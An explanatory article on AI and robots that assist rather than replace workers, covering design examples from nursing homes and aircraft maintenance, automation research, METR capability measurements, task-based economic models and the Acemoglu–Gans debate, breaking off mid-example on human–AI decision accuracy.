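# AI and robots that assist workers instead of replacing them: the case, the designs and the evidence

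## What it means for AI or a robot to assist a worker

AI or a robot can take over a task from a worker, or it can support a worker who goes on doing it. Engineers, psychologists and economists have argued for supporting workers since the early decades of computing, under names such as symbiosis, collaboration and augmentation. Their arguments concern safety, output, pay and how people deal with each other at work.

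A care worker on the night shift in a nursing home checks that residents are safe in bed, moves people who cannot move themselves, writes up the night's events and talks to whoever is awake. For each of these tasks, the home could buy a machine that helps the worker do it or one that does it instead.

| Task | Replacing design | Assistive design |
|---|---|---|
| Night monitoring | Sensors watch every room, the home ends its night rounds, and staff enter only when an alarm sounds | The sensors send alerts to the care worker, who still walks the rounds and decides which room comes first |
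| Lifting | A robot moves the resident from bed to wheelchair by itself | A powered hoist takes the weight while the care worker positions and steadies the resident |
| Notes | Software records the shift and files the report | Software drafts the report, and the care worker corrects and signs it |
| Conversation | A talking robot keeps the resident company | Software reminds the care worker that the resident's daughter visited on Sunday, and the care worker does the talking |

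The sensors in the first row are the same in both columns, but the columns differ in how the home staffs the night and who decides what to do about an alert.

### Tasks, jobs and who decides

A *task* is a unit of work within a job, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The unit is elastic. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat tasks as the building blocks of work but grant that one can define them broadly or narrowly. *Replacement* means that a machine performs a task that a worker used to perform. Economists call this automation, and they count it as automation even when the worker keeps the job. In an *assistive design* the machine supports a worker who still performs or decides the task. *Decision support* is the usual form this takes in software: the program gives the worker a prediction, a recommendation or a draft, and leaves the decision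 to the worker. (Acemoglu and colleagues use a finer scheme, with five types of technology.)

A tool can both replace and assist the same worker, depending on how broadly the work is defined. Software that drafts a care worker's notes replaces the worker in the task of typing them. It assists with the broader task of keeping an accurate record of a resident, because the worker still checks the draft and answers for it. At the level of the whole job, the answer depends on whether the care home lets the worker spend the half hour saved with residents or shortens the shift.

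A tool that replaces a worker's expertise can be hard to recognize when a person still does the physical work. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an aircraft maintenance tool, with cameras and sensors on a hard hat, that leads an untrained person through an inspection step by step. They expect it to lower mechanics' pay, because airlines would no longer need the training that the pay rewards. They contrast it with a tool that suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who needs experience to use it. This second tool also completes the compliance paperwork itself, so it replaces the mechanic in one task while assisting with the rest of the job.

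Whether a design is assistive depends more on who decides, and whether the worker may refuse the machine's advice, than on whether a person is present. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes two manufacturers that buy the same AI for quality control and scheduling. In the first, supervisors receive the recommendations and frontline workers receive instructions. In the second, operators see each recommendation with an explanation and may override it, and the firm reviews the division of tasks between people and the machine every quarter. In the paper's account, the second firm is more productive and has lower staff turnover.

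The two firms are an illustration, though Espinal Maya insists that they capture a documented pattern. There is little evidence on the points the illustration depends on most. Of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's own systematic review, 14 dealt with who has the authority to decide, and only 4 with how firms divide tasks between people and AI.

### Two kinds of human contact

*Human contact* means direct dealings between people at work, both among colleagues and between workers and the people they serve, such as residents, patients or customers. A machine can increase one kind of contact while reducing the other.

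A tool can preserve a care worker's contact with residents while reducing contact with colleagues. A heavy transfer often takes two care workers. With a hoist, one may manage alone, and the resident still has a person at the bedside. But the second care worker is elsewhere, and a newcomer loses a chance to watch an experienced colleague handle a frightened resident. Drafting software can have a similar effect. It may let the care worker look at the resident instead of a screen, but also end the habit of asking the previous shift what happened. A promise that a robot "preserves human contact" therefore means little unless it specifies who stays in contact with whom.

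More contact with staff is not always better for residents. Some would rather sleep through the night than have someone open the door every two hours, and some may prefer a machine's help with washing to a stranger's.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement of the assistive idea is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

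Licklider contrasted this partnership with a kind of system that was already common in large control centres. Engineers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, and people filled the gaps. He wrote that the people in such systems were "there more to help than to be helped". The hard-hat tool for aircraft inspection would fit that description sixty-six years later. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it quite possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and that the best years of joint work would come before then. He put that interval at 15 years but added that it "may be 10 or 500".

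Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out what happens to the people who fill the gaps. Her examples in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks human operators unreliable gives the machine everything a machine can do. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge showed that each half of that leftover job undermines the other:

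- Skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may now be an inexperienced one, and a breakdown calls for more skill than an ordinary day does.
- Taking over requires a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get it. Someone whom an alarm summons has no such time.
- Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.
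- The firm installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

The problem also takes time to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand and still rely on that knowledge. Their successors will not have it. This loss of ability, or of the chance to acquire it, is called *deskilling*. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which almost never need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. In the nursing home, deskilling would matter when a robot stopped with a resident halfway out of bed, and a care worker who had watched it do the lifting for two years had to take over by hand.

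People who quote Bainbridge in favour of assistive design tend to leave out that the paper criticises assistance nearly as much as automation. It cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. In one comparison, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but the autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggested that aid is useful when the workload is heavy. Operators also have to know which tasks the computer is handling, or the two will work like a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

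Researchers still build on the paper. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to training and procedures. The reason it gives is that all of these treat variation in human performance as a fault, even though few of them would work without that variation.

### How things stand in late 2026

For a long time, the simplest reason to keep a worker in a task was that the machine could not do it alone. Acemoglu and colleagues still use a version of this reason. They argue that a tool that automates a task has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that collaborates with a worker can help without being infallible, as a stethoscope helps a doctor. This argument works well for stethoscopes but is harder to apply to decision support, which gives the worker a conclusion. A worker who cannot tell a bad conclusion from a good one adds no protection against the tool's errors.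 Researchers call it *overreliance* when a worker accepts wrong advice and could have known better.

AI is quickly becoming able to do more software work. The non-profit METR tests AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, and measures their ability by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By September OpenAI was describing a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks a few days long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)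 says people at the company still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Agents do less well on real work than on tests. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI put their success rate at 46% on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. METR gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its test tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten background knowledge and results that no program can grade.

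AI also lags in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

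An employer with a well-specified software task and an automatic way to check the result can now often hand the whole task to AI. Keeping a worker on it then needs a reason other than the machine's inability, such as training a junior programmer or having someone answer for the result. The nursing home is further from being able to hand over its work. Acemoglu and colleagues judge the core tasks of health-care workers unsuited to full automation "at least at present", and a 50% success rate would be useless for lifting people out of bed. But writing the notes looks much more like work that AI already does well.

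### What researchers measure

Studies of these designs measure safety, efficiency and relationships. Safety covers harm to both the person served and the worker, and a design can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, a hoist might protect a care worker's back but bruise the resident. Safety also includes deskilling, which may show only when the machine fails. Efficiency is how much output of a given quality a given amount of work produces. A person with AI may do better than the same person without it (the augmentation gain) but still do worse than the AI alone, in which case there is no synergy. To study relationships, researchers count how often colleagues ask each other for help, observe how long staff spend with residents, or ask staff and residents how they feel about these interactions.

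The outcomes can conflict. Ending night rounds saves hours and may let residents sleep, but it also removes the visits when a care worker would notice that someone is frightened.

### How researchers measure it

In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide at random who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the tool or chance. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the study compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either helps a person who would otherwise work unaided. Trials also tend to be short, so they can miss the fading of skill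 that worried Bainbridge, which takes months or years.

An *effect size* states how large a difference is. It can be a ratio, like METR's 1.8. When studies measure different things, researchers often divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

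Suppose care workers take an average of 30 minutes to write their notes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and those who use drafting software take an average of 25. The effect size is −0.5, which means that those with the software take half a standard deviation less time. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. This rule doesn't account for how important the outcome is, and a small effect on deaths matters more than a large effect on typing.

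Employers seldom assign robots at random, so researchers often need a *before-and-after comparison with controls*. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 6 a year per 100 workers in care homes that buy lifting robots, and from 10 to 8 over the same period in homes that buy none. Something else, perhaps better training, was already reducing injuries, so the estimated effect of the robots is a fall of 2, not 4. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the robots. If the homes that bought robots also had the most energetic managers, the estimate would include any fall in injuries due to the managers.

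An *instrumental variable* is a way around that problem. The researcher looks for something that makes some homes more likely to buy robots but has no other connection to injuries, such as a subsidy offered in one region but not in its neighbour. For example, the subsidy might raise the share of homes with robots by 20 percentage points, while average injuries in the region fall by 1 per 100 workers relative to the neighbour. If the subsidy affected injuries only through the robots, the whole fall came from that extra fifth of homes, so the robots prevented about 5 injuries per 100 workers there (1 ÷ 0.2). This estimate applies to homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, and may be wrong for those that would have bought them anyway. It is also invalid if the region paid for something else that affects injuries at the same time, such as extra staff, and the researcher can't rule that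 out from the injury figures alone.

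## The economic case for assisting workers, and its critics

Economists who argue for assisting workers are mostly concerned with pay. They worry that machines will make workers' knowledge worth less, and think different machines could make it worth more. In a February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many technologies don't meet that definition, including some that leave the worker in charge of the task.

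### Why expertise earns money

In the United States an air traffic controller earns about $145,000 a year and a school crossing guard about $40,000, though both work to prevent collisions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how hard each worker is to replace. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. They define *expertise* as the know-how a particular task requires, and it earns a good wage only if somebody will pay for the task and few people can do it.

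A machine can lower pay by doing a task itself, so that nobody needs the know-how, or by letting many more people do the task. It can raise pay by creating demand for know-how that few people have yet, as with data science. US statistical agencies first recognised the occupation in 2018, and by 2024 it had 246,000 workers earning a median of $113,000 a year.

### Five types of technology

The paper sorts technologies into five types. All five raise output per hour, but they differ in how they affect the value of expertise and the *labour share*, the part of the value produced that goes to workers as pay.

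| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Barely changes |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine gets better at the task it already does | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Barely changes |
| Automation: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
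| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do tasks that used to need experts | A pulse oximeter, with which a medical technician reads blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for the experts | May rise or fall |
| New task creation: people have to learn work that did not exist | Fibre-optic and Ethernet networks, which electricians had to learn to plan and install | Rises | Rises |

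Acemoglu and colleagues think only new task creation is unambiguously good for workers, because it increases demand for expertise without reducing demand for the expertise workers already have. They also think it has been the main force offsetting automation. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs don't always require new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and they paid little because most people could learn them quickly. New work also doesn't always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mainly hit production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more schooling.

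Some automation does workers little harm because it takes over tasks that employers don't hire them for. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over generative AI. Both technologies took over part of their work, but studios pay them for stories, not typing. By the same reasoning, software that drafts a care worker's notes should have little effect on the worker's pay, because nursing homes don't hire people for their typing.

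The five types do not correspond to the distinction between assisting workers and replacing them. A powered hoist augments labour, a tablet that guides a new care assistant through dressing a wound levels expertise, and a sensor system may create the new task of interpreting a resident's sleep data. All three assist workers, but only the last clearly raises what they can earn.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

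The paper's main example is a set of three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics, a trade with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000.

- The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* is the hard-hat tool for untrained workers. It is automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to cut pay even if airlines respond to the lower costs by hiring more technicians.
- The *AMT Assistant* is the tool that advises trained mechanics. It also sets them realistic practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. Mechanics can take on rare faults that they could not handle before, which is new work. Novices also reach expert level sooner, so experienced mechanics face more competition.
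- *AMT Liftoff* retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, first in a virtual workshop and then with live support in the field. The paper judges it unequivocally pro-worker, because almost nobody does that work yet.

The Assistant and Liftoff are nearly the same software. They get different verdicts because the Assistant enters a trade full of experienced people, while Liftoff enters one with almost nobody in it. Liftoff's better verdict may not last. In a few years its first trainees will be the experienced people, and a "Liftoff II" that trains their rivals faster may be unwelcome. The three economists raise this case themselves and say it worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice.

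Even the Automator would have winners. It would open the trade to people who now do worse-paid work, as ride-hailing apps did for driving. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States went from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. (The paper's main text gives the rise in numbers as around 60 per cent, but the figures in its endnotes make it 170 per cent.)

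### The task model

Behind these verdicts is a model of the whole economy as a set of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, used a simple version. An economy produces its output by completing a range of tasks numbered from N − 1 to N, so the range always has a length of one. The higher a task's number, the greater the advantage people have over machines in doing it. Machines do every task below a threshold, I, and people do the rest. If buyers spend the same share of income on every task, then people, who do N − I of the tasks, earn that share of the income:

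labour share = N − I

With output Y and L workers, the wage is the workers' share of output divided among them:

wage = (N − I) × Y ÷ L

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40, so the labour share is 0.60. Output is 100 and there are 100 workers, each earning 0.60. Automation then raises I to 0.50 and output by 10 per cent. The wage becomes 0.50 × 110 ÷ 100 = 0.55, about 8 per cent lower. Output would have to rise by 20 per cent, to 120, to keep the wage at 0.60. Workers lose most from a machine that is barely cheaper than they are, because it takes over their task and adds almost nothing to output.

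New tasks have the opposite effect. If N rises from 1 to 1.1 while I stays at 0.50, the oldest tasks, which machines do, drop out of production. People now do all the tasks from 0.50 to 1.1, and the labour share returns to 0.60. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that automation always lowers the labour share and that new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

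The second "always" is partly true by definition, because their model defines new tasks as ones in which people have the advantage. If AI could do each new task as soon as it appeared, I would rise along with N and the labour share would not recover. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI able to outdo people at everything is a long way off. Their conclusion about new tasks depends on that judgment, which looks safer for electricians than for programmers, given how quickly AI agents are taking on longer software tasks.

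Labour's share of US manufacturing's value added fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. By the formula, value added per worker had to rise by about 61 per cent just to keep average pay level (0.74 ÷ 0.46 = 1.61). In the economy as a whole, the share fell from 58 to 52 per cent, which required a rise of only about 12 per cent. American output per worker grew by much more than that, so the shrinking labour share did not by itself make the average worker poorer. Particular groups suffered the more serious losses, which a model with one kind of worker cannot represent.

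Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, estimated those losses for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. These comparisons between groups leave out any productivity gains that all groups shared, so a group that fell behind the others may still have ended up with higher pay than it had in 1980. The estimates support the claim that losing tasks hurts workers and gaining new ones helps them, but the data stop before generative AI, so they provide little evidence about the tools that most people now call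 assistive.

### How assistance can cut jobs

In the simple model, a tool that makes workers faster at their own tasks raises output (Y) without changing the range of tasks they do (N − I), so wages go up. A single occupation can fare worse because buyers may not want much more of what it produces.

Suppose a tool lets each worker in an occupation produce 25 per cent more, and the price falls in step, to 80 per cent of what it was (1 ÷ 1.25). The effect on jobs depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Writing it as e:

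employment after ÷ employment before = 1.25^(e − 1)

- With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases rise by about 12 per cent. Fewer workers can produce that, and employment falls by about 11 per cent.
- With an elasticity of 1, purchases rise by 25 per cent and employment does not change.
- With an elasticity of 2, purchases rise by 56 per cent and employment rises by 25 per cent.

In all of these cases, the machine did not take over anyone's tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", because such a technology can lower the wages of the workers it helps.

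Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, turns this into an objection to the whole programme, arguing that whether people's expertise gains value depends on the economy and can't be determined by inspecting the tool. Fertiliser takes over none of a farm's tasks, but it makes food cheaper, and because people don't eat much more as a result, farms end up needing fewer workers. Cash machines did take over part of bank tellers' work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and teller employment held up. Critics of intervention often leave out what happened next, as AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) does. Tadepalli adds that teller jobs fell later, when phones let customers bank without visiting a branch. This later fall is a weaker argument against the five types than the fertiliser example, because a banking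 app does take over tasks that tellers used to perform.

The nursing home is similar to the fertiliser case because faster note-writing won't bring in more residents. Care workers keep their hours only if the home, or whoever funds it, wants more care for each resident.

### Why employers might choose replacement anyway

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that the market supplies too few tools that make workers more productive, even though such tools should make money for the firms that buy them. They blame incentives, habit and ideology.

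The paper's clearest argument about incentives concerns workers who earn more than they could get elsewhere. Economists call the difference a *rent*. Suppose a factory pays a worker $50 an hour, the worker could earn $35 in the next-best job, and a machine could do the work for $45. Buying the machine saves the factory $5 an hour but costs the worker $15, so together they are $10 worse off. The economy is now spending $45 on machinery to free a worker who produces only $35 of value elsewhere. The paper cites evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive to automate, because it makes the firm less dependent on union members.

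American tax law adds to the problem because firms pay more tax when they hire people than when they buy software. A machine can therefore cost less than a worker after tax even if it costs more before tax.

The paper describes *path dependence* among AI developers, meaning that past choices make it cheaper to continue in the same direction. The leading firms already know how to build automation software and sell it to large businesses. Start-ups build on those firms' platforms and often hope to be bought by one of them. At a panel reported in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu added that electricians and teachers need reliable tools built on data from their own fields, which general-purpose models do not provide. Some such tools exist, including Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians, but the panel thought most large vendors make their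 money from automation, scale and data collection.

The third explanation is a belief among AI researchers that the field's highest goal is a machine that exceeds people at everything. In Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026), Acemoglu said that other visions had AI complementing people, but a "replacing humans agenda" took hold. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is consistent with that account. It is harder to show that the belief changes which products reach employers.

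The evidence for the shortage itself is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their assessment informal, say that no authoritative estimates exist, and allow that the market may correct itself in time if the neglected tools are really profitable. In the abstract published by the think tank Brookings, the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while in the working-paper version they "may lead to underinvestment", a more cautious wording that fits the evidence better.

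### What governments might do

The paper lists nine policy directions. Governments could use their spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff, hire their own AI specialists, fund research into how people and AI can work together, and run prize competitions for developers. They could also tax hiring and software equally, enforce competition law against the dominant AI firms, and give workers a say in how employers deploy AI. Finally, governments could protect workers whose expertise becomes training data, and loosen occupational licensing so that, for example, nurse practitioners with good tools can do more of what doctors do.

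Tadepalli divides the list into policies that try to change the technology, such as grants and prizes, and policies that change the incentives to automate, such as tax reform and antitrust. Grants and prizes are hard to target. For example, a committee that funds a search tool for patent examiners cannot know whether the patent office will use the time saved to examine applications more thoroughly or to hire fewer examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss such a tool and conclude only tentatively that it is pro-worker. Tadepalli finds the incentive policies coherent but regards them as redistribution under a more attractive name. That is unfair to the tax proposal, because if the tax code makes firms buy machines that cost more than the labour they save, taxing machines and labour equally would increase total output as well as change who gets it.

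### Gans's objections

Joshua Gans, an economist and co-author of *Prediction Machines*, a book about the economics of AI, published a reply that he opens by admitting he is very annoyed. Gans shares the aim of distributing income more equally but doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

One objection is that the definition's two requirements appear to conflict. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and a tool that expands workers' capabilities makes it less scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues can answer this, because in their account the value of expertise also depends on demand. A technology can raise demand for a skill faster than people acquire it, as the spread of large datasets did for data scientists. The requirements are therefore compatible, but a tool that makes a skill easier to learn will eventually erode the premium on that skill, as the example of Liftoff II shows.

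Gans's best-known example is education, which also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly, and mass schooling ended that advantage. Nobody concludes from this that schools are bad for workers, including Acemoglu and colleagues. They call levelling technologies ambiguous and say explicitly that a technology can fail their definition of "pro-worker" and still be desirable. That keeps their position consistent, but if something as good as universal schooling can fall outside the category, the category is a poor guide to what a government should fund. Their own policy proposals go beyond it, since looser licensing would speed up levelling at the expense of doctors and other licensed experts.

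Neither side discusses one difference between schools and levelling tools, which is that people keep what they learn at school and can take it to another employer or to a kind of work nobody has thought of yet. A technician who uses a pulse oximeter may know no more about blood than before, and has nothing to take to another job if the employer keeps the device. For workers, a tool that teaches is therefore more like a school than a tool that only supplies answers is.

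Gans also asks what the market has mispriced. With fossil fuels, economists could point to the cost of pollution, which the buyer of the fuel did not pay. Gans finds no equivalent in the paper and calls its proposals a laundry list with no clear line to a cause. This is right about some of them, since it is hard to see which market failure a prize competition or looser licensing would correct. But the argument about rents does rest on a wrong price, because the wage that the factory saves is higher than the value of what the worker could produce elsewhere. The tax argument rests on another. Ideology is the weakest of the three explanations by this standard, because if developers were ignoring profitable tools out of conviction, a rival could make money by selling them, unless the dominant firms could keep rivals out.

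Much of the case is still a forecast. The paper's teaching tool, for example, does not exist yet. It would analyse pupils' quizzes and suggest to the teacher how to group the class. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are among the people developing it, and they plan to test it first in a large Indian state. Gans hopes that it will work as described but points out that it might simply let more people teach effectively, which would make it a levelling tool.

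### Who would do the steering

In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed a short statement calling for institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), its four organisers included Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal, Gans's co-author on *Prediction Machines*.

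Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, refused to sign because the statement named no policies and his signature might seem to endorse whatever its authors proposed later. He also thinks steering AI is a bad idea, because inventors cannot tell in advance whether their work will replace people or complement them. James Watt, for example, could not have listed the uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries boomed. Smith also expects that a panel of experts in charge of steering would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. The blog of AEI, a free-market think tank, adds that planners lack the knowledge that businesses gain from their own operations.

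These objections to steering apply to any plan in which officials choose technologies one by one. They have less force against equal taxes or competition policy, which don't require forecasts about particular tools. They may also overstate what the proposers want. According to The Hamilton Project, which hosted the launch of the three economists' paper, Autor asked only that AI be steered "modestly" towards socially beneficial uses. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a social media exchange in which Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions, and not only experts, should decide the direction of so important a technology. Gans agrees that people in AI laboratories are already pressing their own choices on everyone else. But in reply to a proposal to confine AI to safe domains, he warns that such limits would leave experimentation to a few.

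AEI ends with the hope that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will eventually follow. They may, but in the task model, when machines take over a sixth of the workers' tasks, output rises by 10 per cent and wages fall by 8 per cent. Higher wages could take most of a career to arrive.

### Whether the market undervalues human contact

These arguments give no reason to keep a care worker at the bedside if a machine can do the same tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a note that they consider only market value and leave aside intrinsic, spiritual and ethical value. A separate argument for assistive design is that human contact has value that prices do not reflect. For this to be an economic argument, its proponents must explain why the price would be wrong.

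Care workers may earn little because many people could do the job, so their low pay does not prove that residents place little value on their company. Crossing guards are paid little for the same reason, though parents care a great deal about them.

The argument also fails where customers choose and pay for the service themselves. Many bank customers chose their phones when they could still have visited a teller, and some diners pay extra for a restaurant with waiters. In both cases, customers have weighed human contact against its price or inconvenience, so a government has no obvious error to correct.

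A nursing home is different because the person who receives the contact often neither chooses the home nor pays for it. A resident with dementia cannot compare homes, and relatives do not see what happens at night. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of all health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. A public payer can count staff hours, doses and falls, but it has no good way to measure whether anyone sat with a frightened resident. A home that ends its night rounds therefore keeps the savings while its residents bear the loss. This is the same problem as in the pollution example, so it meets Gans's standard better than the complaint about ideology does.

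Contact among colleagues is an intermediate case. A newcomer who watches an experienced care worker learns skills that are useful in any care home, so an employer who pays for that time may be training a competitor's staff. Employers may therefore provide too little of it. But staff who work alone are harder to keep, and the home itself pays for that.

Even where the market undervalues contact, assistive design is not always the remedy. The paper describes an AI assistant that gives cleaners task prompts and feedback and checks their finished work. The three economists class it as potentially pro-worker and list savings in managers' time among the benefits to employers, so it may well reduce the time cleaners spend with a supervisor. Other machines can add contact. Couriers in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put those with hearing impairments at a disadvantage until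 one delivery platform added a tool that converts between speech and text. Their customer ratings then caught up with those of other couriers. Fully automating the care worker's notes could also increase contact, if the home gave the time saved to residents. A public payer who wants more contact could buy it directly, by paying for staff time with residents whatever tools the home uses.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz connect the argument about pay with the argument about well-being. In an early draft, *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), they started from the premise that everyone able to work should have access to a well-paid job, perhaps because jobs give people meaning. In the new version, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology does more good where social safety nets work badly. As machines reduce the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises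 at first. Beyond a certain point it declines, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. Any remaining steering should then aim more at human well-being than at workers' productivity. A nursing home that had reached this point would send a person on the night rounds because of what the visit meant to the resident and the care worker, and part of the care worker's income would have to come from a source other than wages.

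## Laboratory experiments: when a person with AI beats either alone

Most of the economic arguments are based on the assumption that a tool that assists a worker also improves the work. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by giving the same task to people, to an AI system, and to people who see the AI's answer before giving their final one.

The augmentation gain is how much better people score with AI than without it, and synergy is how much better they score with AI than the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. The augmentation gain was 14 percentage points, but synergy was −4, so a travel site that cared only about accuracy would have done better using the AI alone.

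Augmentation is the measure that matters when law, ethics or safety rules prevent the AI from acting alone. An employer who could let the AI act alone but reports only an augmentation gain has not made the comparison with the cheapest option, the AI by itself.

### What 106 experiments found

The hotel experiment is one of 106 that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people, for AI and for the two together. The papers came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them was far weaker than today's. The results are out of date on what AI can do, though perhaps less so on how people handle its advice.

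The papers yielded 370 effect sizes in Hedges' g, a version of the standardised effect size with a correction for small samples:

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when the task was to choose between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
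| Synergy when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something involves a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and then the person picked the final answer, so the AI saved no work and the person could contribute only by picking well.

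Only three of the experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance. They averaged +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular tool, because nearly all the variation between results (97.7 per cent) was due to something other than chance, and the analysis explains only part of it. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where combining the two can help most. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the negative average, since journals would be more likely to favour experiments in which the combination worked.

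### When overriding the software helps

A numerical example shows why the better party's advantage is so easy to lose. Suppose that software in the nursing home and a care worker both judge, for each of 100 sensor readings, whether the resident needs a visit. The software is wrong on 15 readings and the worker on 20, including 8 that both get wrong.

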